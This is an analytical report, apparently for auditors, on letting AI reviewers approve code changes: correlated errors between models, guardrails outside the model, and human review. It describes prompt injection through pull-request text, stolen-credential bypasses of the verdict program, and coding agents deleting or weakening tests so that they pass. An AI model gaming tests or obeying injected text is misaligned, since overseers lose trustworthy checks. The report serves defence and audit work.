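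These figures apply only if a change needs both approvals. If the project requires one approval and either reviewer can give it, a defective change passes whenever at least one reviewer misses the defect. If each reviewer misses 20% of defects, adding a second reviewer raises the share of defective changes that pass from 20% to 28% at ρ = 0.5, and to 36% if the reviewers' errors are independent.

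False blocks have their own correlation, and a higher one helps because the pair then blocks fewer sound changes. If each reviewer blocks 8% of sound changes and either can block a change alone, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the pair's rate of false blocks from the 15.4% calculated earlier to 11.7%. An ideal pair would miss different defects but falsely block the same changes.

### Estimating ρ from a shared test set

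To estimate ρ, the auditor gives both reviewers the same defective changes in separate pull requests and counts how often they miss the same ones. Song's experiment supplies real numbers. Claude and GPT-5.4 each reviewed the 30 items once, in fresh sessions and with the same prompt:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
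| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

For a table like this, the correlation is:

ρ = (both found × both missed − only first found × only second found) / √(first found × first missed × second found × second missed)

The phi coefficient between Claude's and GPT-5.4's error detections is (35 × 65 − 21 × 29) / √(56 × 94 × 64 × 86) = 1,666 / 5,383, or 0.31. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those that Claude missed.

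With independent errors, both models would have missed about 94 × 86 / 150 = 54 errors, not 65. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, give a way to check whether such an excess could be chance. If the reviewers miss *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* defects, the number of joint misses has a standard deviation of:

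√[*F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))]

This comes to 2.9, so the 11 extra joint misses are 3.8 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance would very rarely produce that.

The size of ρ is less certain. With 150 errors, it could be between about 0.16 and 0.46, and an auditor would need 400 or more defects to narrow the range to about 0.1 either way. Song's figures also depend on a program that matched findings to planted errors. It counted any finding on the right line as a match, even one that described a different problem.

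Two models can have correlated errors simply because some defects are hard for everyone. In the earlier example, the reviewer misses 5% of the 120 easy defects and 55% of the 80 hard ones. If a second reviewer has the same miss rates and errs independently of the first within each group, both miss the same 0.3 easy defects and 24.2 hard ones on average, or about 12% of the 200. Each misses 25% on its own, so ρ is 0.32, almost the same as in Song's data.

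ρ therefore depends on the mix of defects in the test set. If the auditor tested the same two reviewers on hard defects alone, ρ would be zero, yet 30% of the defects would get past both reviewers. So the test set should resemble the company's own defects, and the auditor should report the joint miss rate for each important kind of defect, such as missing permission checks.

A repeat run of the first reviewer is a useful baseline for judging a second model. In the earlier example, two runs of one model each missed 25% of defects on average and both missed 18%, so ρ was about 0.63. A second model with a similar miss rate is worth more than a repeat run only if its ρ with the first model is lower. The result may not last, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a company should measure ρ again whenever either model changes.

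### Evidence that models share errors

The largest study of shared errors covers general questions instead of code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

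Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. As models improve, models from different companies may therefore become less useful as checks on each other.

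These percentages are not values of ρ. Two code reviewers that are both wrong about a defective change always agree, because the only wrong verdict is to approve it, whereas a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers.

Nogueira and colleagues studied code, although their models wrote programs instead of reviewing them. Twelve models solved 224 programming problems in five languages. The researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests and grouped the rest, with the majority deciding each result. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When one model had written every program in the group, the shares fell to 27% and 24%.

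The programs failed together even more often on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Many security flaws also involve unusual inputs, so average results may overstate how much a second model helps with these flaws. The choice of models also made a large difference, with GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash sharing far fewer failures than some pairs of weaker models.

Changing the prompt made almost no difference in that study, so giving the same model a new role may add little as a second opinion. Song found a little more variety in a small security audit of two C libraries, in which three models each played attacker, defender and architect. On average, 23% of findings overlapped when one model changed roles and 15% when different models played the same role. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and false alarms also reduce overlap.

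*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models from four vendors on reviewing 150 code changes, two thirds of them with artificial bugs. All five models found something on 55 changes, and none did on 19. Four of the models found no performance bugs, and the fifth found 4.5% of them. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to missing information, because a diff doesn't show how much data the program will handle or how often a piece of code will run. A model from another vendor can't make up for information that neither reviewer receives. Similarly, if a filter removes lock files before two reviewers see a change, both will miss a malicious package, even if the reviewers come from different vendors.

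At the other extreme, *Pramana* (2026) reports a panel of three calls to the same Claude Haiku model, with randomness set to zero. The three verdicts were always identical, so ρ was 1 and the second and third calls added nothing.

### Models that review their own code

When a reviewer runs on the same model as the coding agent, the model may favor its own work, and it may also lack the knowledge to detect its own mistakes.

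*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested models' preferences by asking them to choose between two solutions to the same short Python problem without saying who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solution, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time, which suggests that favouritism doesn't explain all of Claude's preference. The remaining difference seems to have come largely from a preference for documented code. When only one solution contained a built-in description, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. After the researchers gave all the code a uniform style, none of the models showed a significant preference for its own.

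Choosing between two solutions is a different task from approving a change, but the result suggests a simple test. The auditor rewrites the comments and formatting of some defective changes without altering the logic, then checks whether the verdicts differ. If they do, tidy code may be getting a more lenient review.

To measure favouritism, the auditor has to know which code is correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may give its own work higher scores because the work is better. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) deals with this by comparing how many programs a judge accepts with how many pass their tests. That measure can hide errors, because a judge that accepts five broken programs and rejects five sound ones would appear unbiased. An auditor learns more by comparing the reviewer's false approvals and false blocks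 on its own model's changes with those on similar changes by other authors.

A reviewer with no favouritism can still share the author's misunderstandings. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judges' own. The judges marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it matched their own, so they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers share the errors of AI authors in the same way.

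Even so, the evidence doesn't support a general ban on reviewing code with the model that wrote it. On the ten Python programs in Song's experiment, Claude had an F1 score of 40.7% when reviewing its own code, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the original request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 42.1% when it had the request, compared with 24.5% for Claude. Ten programs are too few to settle the matter, but the results are a reason to test both reviewers on the company's own code.

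### Does a second vendor give independent assurance?

A company might defend its process like this:

1. Our second reviewer uses a model from another vendor, so the two models have separate origins.
2. Models with separate origins make different errors.
3. The second reviewer will therefore catch most of what the first one misses.
4. Two approvals therefore give independent assurance that a change is safe.

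A claim that two reviewers have separate origins needs checking. Two review products with different names may run on the same model, and a reviewer that switches providers during an outage may end up on the same model as the other reviewer. Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

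Models from different vendors make partly different errors. In Song's experiment, two fresh Claude reviews both caught 52% of the planted errors that either caught, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review both caught 46%. The difference is modest, and Song warns that it could also come from differences in how many errors each model finds.

A second reviewer may not catch most of what the first one misses. GPT-5.4 caught 29 of the 94 errors that Claude missed. Under the formula, if ρ is 0.5, a reviewer that normally misses 20% of defects will miss 60% of those that got past the first reviewer.

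The final step also leaves out what the reviewers share besides their models. They may receive the same filtered diff and the same instructions, and one administrator may be able to switch both off. They may also work from the same mistaken requirement, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* identifies as a fault that no combination of models can correct. If a ticket mistakenly calls for giving all support staff access to customers' payment details, both reviewers have good reason to approve a change that does so.

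A partly independent second reviewer still lowers the miss rate whenever both reviewers must approve and the second catches anything the first missed. The company in the running example has 50 false approvals among its 200 defective changes. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut them to about 13 if its errors were independent, and to about 24 with a ρ of 0.31. Even in the second case, catching 26 more defects may well justify the extra false blocks. Experiments also show gains. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five models together identified 20 of 24 flaws in a set of AI benchmark tasks, while the best single model identified 13. In Song's data, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews.

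The company should still compare the second vendor with other ways to spend the money. Song found that two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, they caught 76 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using a better second reviewer, whoever made it. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total number of errors caught from 85 to 87.

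## Guardrails that do not depend on the AI reviewer's judgement

All of a company's AI reviewers can approve the same dangerous change, however many it adds. A guardrail is a rule or limit outside the AI reviewers that holds whatever they decide. An auditor can test whether a measure is a guardrail by asking whether it would still hold if every AI reviewer approved everything.

A rule's wording doesn't show whether it depends on the AI reviewer's judgement. Stark describes how the software company Ona automatically approves low-risk changes but excludes database migrations, infrastructure and login logic. The AI agent itself judges whether a change falls under an exclusion, so an agent that approved everything would find that no exclusion applied. Rewind also excludes login code, but an ordinary program applies its rule by comparing the paths of the changed files with a list, so the rule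 would hold even if the AI reviewer approved everything.

Cloudflare's treatment of sensitive files also fails the test, because a path that looks security-related brings in more AI reviewers rather than a person. The extra reviewers may well catch more flaws, so a measure that fails the test can still be worth having.

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the web-hosting company Vercel combines a language model's judgement with fixed rules. The model labels each change high or low risk, and low-risk changes get automatic approval. Whatever the label, a person must review any change that affects 100 or more files or a path listed in CODEOWNERS, a file that names the people responsible for each part of a repository. The model labels 92% of security changes as high risk, and only the fixed rules can require human review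 of the other 8%.

Mergify, which sells tools for handling pull requests, uses a similar test. It considers guardrails separate from the model if a company can replace the model without changing them. This test is easier to pass, because Ona could replace its model and keep the same written exclusions, but a model would still decide when they apply.

| Measure | Does it hold if the AI approves everything? |
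|---|---|
| Instructions telling the AI never to approve login changes | No |
| Extra AI reviewers for sensitive files | No |
| A risk grade calculated from the AI's findings | No |
| A program that sends listed paths to a person | Yes |
| A size limit that a program checks | Yes |
| Required tests | Yes |
| A daily cap on AI approvals | Yes |
| A delay before merging | Yes, but it stops nothing unless someone objects |
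| Staged release with automatic rollback | Yes, for faults that monitoring can detect |

### Rewind's verdict program and policy file

At Rewind, more than a dozen specialist AI reviewers examine each change. Each looks for one kind of problem, such as weak tests, risky database migrations or code that could mix up different customers' data, and gives every finding a severity and a confidence score. A separate program then turns the findings into a risk grade and a verdict: approve, request changes, or send to a human. The program is a few hundred lines of ordinary code with its own tests, so North can explain to an auditor why the bot approved a particular change.

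This separation makes the decision easier to explain, but it isn't a guardrail by itself. If the specialists never found a problem, the program would grade every change as low risk and approve it unless another rule applied.

The most important of those other rules are in a policy file, which lists the paths that always need a human reviewer, including those for authentication, authorisation, secrets, encryption and anything that affects who may approve future changes. The specialists' findings can't override the list, and a designated owner must approve any edit to the file. Changes of more than about 10,000 lines also go to a human reviewer.

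North's example of a dangerous change is a 12-line migration that adds an index to a table with 50 million rows, which can lock the table and take the service down. Rewind's system raises the risk grade when a specialist reports such a migration. If the specialist misses it, the program can act only if that repository's list includes its migrations folder. An auditor should check the list for every repository with a large database.

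Rewind made a separate list for each repository, because a folder that is harmless in one may handle customer credentials in another. An AI model scanned each repository and proposed paths. People then removed some of them and added others the model had missed.

A list of forbidden paths goes out of date as the code grows. If a team creates a folder for a new login method, the AI may approve changes there until somebody adds the folder to the list. A list of permitted paths is safer, because changes in a new folder need human review until somebody adds that folder to the list. GitHub lets administrators enable Copilot's approvals for chosen paths only.

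### Merging, shadow mode and the second vendor

Rewind doesn't let a bot both write and merge a change. The AI reviewer may approve a bot's pull request, but a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for the result. However, nothing forces that person to read the code first.

The rule also depends on recognising which changes a bot wrote. Many developers run coding agents under their own accounts, so an agent's pull request may look human-written. An auditor should find out how Rewind's tools would classify such a pull request.

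Before its approvals counted, the reviewer ran in shadow mode for a week on more than 400 repositories. Staff reviewed its disagreements with human reviewers and fixed the problems they found. Shadow mode can show whether the verdict program sends the right files to a person, but not whether GitHub would refuse to merge them without that person's approval, because the AI's approvals have no effect yet.

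Rewind also tried making GitHub Copilot's review a required second check. Copilot sometimes replied only that it couldn't review the change, which held up changes that Rewind's own reviewer had approved. Engineers still see Copilot's findings, but these no longer affect the verdict.

According to North, the requirement brought no safety benefit. That may be right, but North doesn't report how many defects Copilot found that Rewind's specialists had missed. A program could also ignore a message that Copilot was unable to review the change, but send the change to a person when Copilot reports a serious flaw.

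### Thirteen ways the reviewer could fail

ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, requires a risk assessment. Rewind's assessment lists thirteen ways its reviewer could fail, and North names seven of them. For each one, staff rated the likelihood and worst credible impact, recorded the safeguards, and rated the remaining risk as low or minimal. A few have a high impact, and Rewind accepted those in writing because several independent safeguards would have to fail at once.

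An auditor can check this reasoning by crossing out every safeguard that relies on the AI's judgement and looking at what is left. For the seven failures that North names, the result is roughly as follows:

| Failure | What still holds | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| The bot approves a flawed change, approves a malicious one, or misses a small but serious risk | Path list, size limit, required tests | A defect in an ordinary file that passes the tests |
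| A model upgrade makes the verdicts worse | The same | More of these defects |
| The list of findings the bot should ignore grows too long | Each entry expires after 90 days unless someone renews it | Defects of the ignored kind until then |
| Someone tampers with the policy file | The file's owner must approve the edit | A bad edit that the owner approves |
| Someone steals the bot's credentials | Rules that GitHub itself enforces | Anything that only the verdict program would have stopped |

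Stolen credentials are the most difficult case because a thief could post an approval in the bot's name without running the verdict program, bypassing its path list. GitHub can separately require approval from the owners of the same paths, so a careful company would list them in both the program and GitHub.

Rewind's other document for auditors is a controls mapping. For each relevant requirement in SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, it names the mechanism that meets the requirement and the evidence an auditor can ask for. For example, the ban on bots merging their own changes supports separation of duties. The mapping states that the bot can never approve security-sensitive changes, but the program only stops it from approving changes to listed paths, and a security-sensitive change can occur elsewhere. When checking a controls mapping, an auditor should restate each claim in terms of what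 the mechanism checks.

Rewind's two weeks without a revert or incident are self-reported and include the shadow week. Many of the approved changes were one-line updates to the version number of an internal library. The guardrails may never have had to stop a dangerous change, so the results are little evidence that they would stop one.

### Which failures the other guardrails contain

**Required tests** stop changes that break tested behaviour. They protect less if a change can alter the tests. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that coding agents make tests pass by deleting them or weakening what they check. An ordinary program can detect when a change deletes tests and send it to a person. It should also send a person any change to the files that control how the tests run.

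**Least privilege** means giving the reviewer only the access it needs, which limits what a misled reviewer can do beyond giving a wrong verdict. OWASP advises giving review bots no deployment keys and no write access to secrets. Vercel's model has no tools, so it can't run code or open files, and it can return only one of two risk labels. But the PRGuard experiments found that a reviewer that sees only the diff will rarely notice a missing security check. Read-only access to the repository is usually a sensible compromise.

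**Blocking a change when the reviewer fails to answer** keeps an outage from turning into an approval. A system fails closed if an error stops the change, and fails open if an error lets it through. At Vercel, a missing or invalid answer sends the change to a human reviewer. Phamous and colleagues call this "fail-open", but it is fail-closed in the usual sense, because the change gets no automatic approval.

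Partial failures are easier to overlook. Cloudflare stops most of its specialist agents after five minutes and the whole group after 25. If a coordinator treated a missing security report as a clean one, it could approve a change that no security agent had finished reading. The program that issues the verdict should require an explicit "finished" result from every agent that was supposed to run.

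**Volume caps** limit the damage from a sudden fault, such as a model update that makes the reviewer approve everything. Suppose coding agents submit 1,000 changes a day, 2% of them defective, and the company takes five days to notice the fault. Without a cap, the reviewer approves 5,000 changes in that time, about 100 of them defective. A cap of 100 AI approvals a day reduces this to 500 changes, about 10 defective. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has a daily cap for each runbook, which limits how many changes one faulty source can add to the codebase.

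**A delay before merging**, which RADAR also uses, gives people time to object and slower scanners time to finish. At Intercom, merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average, so a colleague who looks at a change only after the merge will often be too late to keep it from users. The delay has no effect unless people or scanners check the waiting changes.

**Staged release and automatic rollback** limit the damage from faults that monitoring can detect, but a permission flaw that triggers no alert still reaches every customer. Rollback restores the old code but can't recover leaked data. It also couldn't restore customers' backups if a mistake in Rewind's retention period deleted them. Paths where a change could do irreversible damage should be on the list that requires human review.

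Vercel also decided in advance to end automatic approval across its whole trial if reverts or rollbacks rose to more than three times their usual rate.

### Treating the author's text as untrusted

Text in a submitted change can sway an AI reviewer's verdict. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and that companies will have to treat this as a lasting risk.

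The first part of the defence is to treat everything the author controls as untrusted. OWASP lists a pull request's title, description, comments and diff as untrusted. Commit messages belong on the list too, along with any linked tickets and instruction files the author can edit. Filtering this text helps somewhat, but David C warns that no list of known bad phrases can cover every rewording.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter with two components. One labels each piece of content by how much GitHub trusts its source, and the other, outside the agent, withholds content whose label is too low. This is useful for comments from strangers, but it can't fully protect a code reviewer, which has to read the change no matter how little the company trusts its author.

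The second part is to keep the final decision and the permissions outside the model. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid AI approval in most companies, where authors may not approve their own changes. OWASP also says that AI approval is no substitute for human review. A company that permits AI approval makes an exception to this advice, and its guardrails determine how large the exception is.

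In practice, the model returns findings or a label, and an ordinary program checks that the answer has the right format, applies the path list and the limits, and only then posts an approval. The model never holds the credentials for approving or merging.

A sample script from Anthropic applies the same principle to releases. When an AI agent asks to release a version to production, the script looks up the change ticket itself. It allows the release only if someone has approved the ticket and the ticket names that exact version, so an agent that wrongly believes it has approval still can't release anything. The script also blocks any release tool for which nobody has written a rule.

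Vercel's system follows most of this advice, and it never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. In the worst case, an attacker could use a trusted account to get dangerous changes approved more than once, as long as each change touches fewer than 100 files, avoids the protected paths and passes the tests. Phamous and colleagues understate this risk when they conclude that a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk pull request approved. Such an attack would succeed by getting a high-risk change labelled low risk.

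### Testing a guardrail with a harmless change

An auditor can test a guardrail by submitting a harmless change that it must stop. For a path rule, the auditor might correct a spelling mistake in a comment in the login code. An AI reviewer has every reason to approve this edit, so if GitHub refuses to merge it without a person's approval, the path rule is probably responsible. The test goes like this:

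1. Write down which rule should stop the change and what should happen.
2. Submit the change from an ordinary developer's account.
3. Wait for the AI reviewer to approve it. In a spare repository with the same settings, a simple program that approves everything can take the reviewer's place.
4. Try to merge the change, and record what stops it.
5. Submit a similar edit to an ordinary file, which should merge. If it doesn't, something other than the path rule may have stopped the first change.

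The choice of account matters because administrators may be able to bypass the rules. SSW, a software consultancy, notes that code-owner rules restrict whose approval counts, but anyone with a bypass permission can still merge. The auditor should get a list of everyone with this permission and ask why each person needs it.

Tests like this are worthwhile because path rules often fail without warning. Arnica's *GitHub CODEOWNERS* describes trials in which settings that looked correct did not work as expected when combined with others. GitHub's *About code owners* explains several ways path rules can fail. GitHub skips any line with a syntax error and ignores the whole file if it is too large. It assigns no owner if the named person doesn't exist or lacks sufficient access. Paths are case-sensitive, so a rule for "Auth" doesn't protect a folder called "auth". A later line can also cancel an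 earlier one. Unless an administrator has turned on the setting that requires code owners' approval, the file only suggests reviewers.

GitLab automatically approves invalid code-owner rules, according to its *Troubleshooting Code Owners*. Before AI reviewers could approve changes, a change that got past an invalid rule would usually still need a colleague's approval. If an AI approval is enough, perhaps nobody will see the change.

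Required tests can also pass without running. On GitHub, a job skipped because of a condition reports "Success", according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. If a filter skips the whole workflow, the check stays pending and blocks the merge. In *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the testing service CircleCI says it had planned to report skipped jobs as successful but decided against it so that required checks would have to run.

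Each guardrail needs its own harmless test:

| Guardrail | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Path list | Edit a comment in every listed folder | A person must approve |
| Path list after a first review | Get approval for an ordinary edit, then push a comment edit to a listed file | A person must approve |
| Policy file | Add a blank line | The file's owner must approve |
| Required tests | Add a test that always fails, then separately cause a required job to be skipped | Neither change merges |
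| Missing answer | Cut off the reviewer's access to its model in a spare repository | The change goes to a person |
| Size limit | Add a text file one line over the limit | The change goes to a person |
| Daily cap | Set the cap to three in a spare repository and submit four small edits | The fourth waits |
| Ban on bots merging | Have a bot account try to merge its own edit | The merge fails |
| Automatic rollback | Release a version that reports false errors to a test system | The old version returns |

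The test after a first review is especially relevant to Rewind. When an author pushes a correction, its reviewer by default checks only whether the author has dealt with the earlier findings. The reviewer's specialists may therefore never read new code included in the correction, so the auditor needs to know whether the path list still applies to that code.

The company should test every listed folder, because a single mistyped line can leave one unprotected even when the others are protected. A script can submit 40 comment edits in a few minutes, so testing them all is quick. The company should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the rules, renames a folder or removes a code owner's access.

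### Does a fixed rule make model errors harmless?

When fixed rules require a person to review certain files, the AI reviewer's mistakes largely don't matter for those files, provided that the person reviews them well. Companies sometimes argue that its mistakes don't matter because the rules keep it away from anything dangerous, but the rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw.

Bates describes a defect at Customer.io that rules of this kind could easily miss. A developer wrote a background job to find inactive users. The job needed only an ID, an activity count and a date, but the developer passed it an existing object that also contained each user's name and email address. The job sent the object to an outside service that stores every request it receives. The code was valid and the tests passed. Customer.io's AI reviewer traced where the data went and sent the change to a human.

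If the AI had approved the change, a path list like Rewind's might not have stopped it, because a background job doesn't have to touch login code, secrets or encryption. PostHog, a product analytics company, has a bot that sends a change to a human if it contains certain words, such as "security" or "privacy", but a change like the one at Customer.io could leak personal data without using either word. A conventional code scanner might not help either, since CodeQL's standard rules found none of the target flaws in MalPR-Bench.

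The running example shows how much still depends on the model. Suppose 80 of the company's 200 defective changes touch listed paths. The AI reviewer wrongly approves 50 defective changes, and if the same proportion of those touch listed paths, the rule sends 20 to a person and 30 go through. If a faulty update makes the reviewer approve everything, the rule sends all 80 defective changes on listed paths to a person and the other 120 go through. That is four times as many as before, although the rule worked correctly in both cases.

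A company can reduce this number by letting the AI approve fewer kinds of change, but this saves its reviewers less time. Even a very narrow permission can include something its writers didn't consider. For example, a rule might let the AI approve only documentation, which many companies would define as any file in Markdown, a common text format. OWASP points out that files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md contain standing instructions for coding agents. Under that rule, the AI reviewer could approve new instructions for the agents that write the company's code.

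## Human reviewers as a check on the AI reviewer

Path lists and size limits stop a dangerous change by sending it to a person, so they work only if that person catches what the AI reviewer missed. The argument that a human in the loop makes AI approval safe has five premises:

1. The person looks at the change.
2. The person has time to read it properly.
3. The person can find the defect.
4. The AI's verdict doesn't sway the person.
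5. The person has the power to block the change.

A defect gets through if the human reviewer doesn't read the change closely, doesn't spot the defect, or doesn't insist on a repair. Suppose reviewers read half of the changes closely, spot half of the defects in those, and insist on a repair for 80% of the defects they spot. They would stop 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, of the defective changes that reach them. In the running example, that is 10 of the AI reviewer's 50 false approvals.

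### Whether people look, and how much time they have

IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* cites the study by He and colleagues, in which human review at one company fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests. According to the study, this happened because the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

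A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. Reviewers at this company also wrote about 9% more comments on pull requests with its AI label than on comparable ones, and took about 20% longer to review them, so they weren't just approving AI-written code without scrutiny.

Public projects on GitHub, by contrast, seem to have moved toward more human review of agent-written code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the figure for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer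 counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. An auditor should count the developer as the author, because separation of duties is meant to stop one person from getting a change through alone.

People may also look less carefully as they get used to AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

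Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Better code would explain that pattern equally well, since it gives reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Their result is compatible with the one from Agarwal and colleagues, because more pull requests can get a human review while each review becomes less thorough.

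AI assistance doesn't reliably save reviewers time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviews took over 5% longer when Meta showed reviewers AI-written fixes for their comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't.

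### How often people find security defects

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a change with two planted vulnerabilities. One put sensitive user data into an error message. The other protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly. Some participants received no special instructions, and others were told to look for security problems:

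| Vulnerability | Found with no special instructions | Found when told to look for security problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data in an error message | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Passwords protected with MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Two other groups got the same security instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist included only points relevant to the change. Neither checklist improved detection significantly.

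The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code online, and they might have taken more care with their own company's product. Their explanations are still a warning for companies that use AI reviewers. Several who missed a flaw had been concentrating on other things, such as structure and readability. Three said finding the flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Staff at a company with an AI security reviewer have good reason to make the same assumption.

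Human reviewers also miss ordinary defects. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted quality problems in short programs, one to seven in each. Developers who had either no help or an ordinary AI review found all of a program's planted problems in only 12 of 48 reviews.

### How the AI's verdict influences people

The same experiment tested what happens when people read an AI review first. The 29 developers completed 72 reviews. They did a third without help, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

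Developers who started with ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. Their final reviews contained a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as for developers working alone, even though ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% on average. If they had searched as well as the developers working alone, and if people and ChatGPT missed problems independently, the final reviews would have contained roughly 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). Part of the shortfall could come from people and ChatGPT finding the same problems. But the developers who started with ChatGPT's review also commented on fewer different lines (371, compared with 484 for those working alone), which suggests that they searched less widely.

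The list of planted problems didn't save time either. Reviews took a median of 37 minutes without help, 42 with ChatGPT's review and 50 with the complete list, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. The experiment had 24 reviews per condition and used a model released in 2023, so it is better evidence of how people behave than of how much a current AI reviewer would help them.

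People may be less swayed by an AI reviewer's verdict when it comes without reasons. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. Agreement with the AI was lowest when it gave only the recommendation and highest, at 89%, when it added review comments. Adding detailed explanations beside the code raised trust further, but agreement was lower than with comments alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail may prompt people to question the AI.

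High agreement is good when the AI is right. To detect undue influence, an auditor needs to compare how often people agree with the AI's wrong verdicts with how often they make the same mistakes without seeing a verdict.

A human reviewer's belief about the AI's accuracy probably also affects how carefully they check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers checked drafts for wrong figures. When the reviewers were told that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewers appear to have been language models working from a prompt, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would react. A company that keeps telling its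 staff how rarely AI-approved changes fail may be discouraging them from checking.

### Whether people can block a change

An auditor can test whether human reviewers have the formal power to block a merge by having one object to a harmless change that the AI has approved, then trying to merge it. Timing also matters, because a reviewer who first sees a change after the merge can only ask for a revert.

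A reviewer's power to hold up a change in practice is harder to test. At the company He and colleagues studied, the technology chief had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, so a reviewer who held up a change also slowed a colleague's progress toward that target. IT Brew reports that Darren Meyer, a researcher at the security company Checkmarx, blames the decline in human review on pressure from markets, managers and investors to ship faster.

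An author's rank can also bias human reviewers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated code labelled as the work of either a "Level 1" or a "Principal" engineer. The seniority label biased their ratings, but a label stating whether the author had used AI did not. The auditor could list changes that one person blocked and another then approved, and check whether the first reviewer's objection was ever resolved.

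### The case for dropping routine human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review and often wait more than a day for a response to their own changes. Code written by an agent usually looks right and passes its tests, and checking it thoroughly takes more effort than most reviewers can give. Approval then becomes a formality that delays changes without assuring the company that they are sound.

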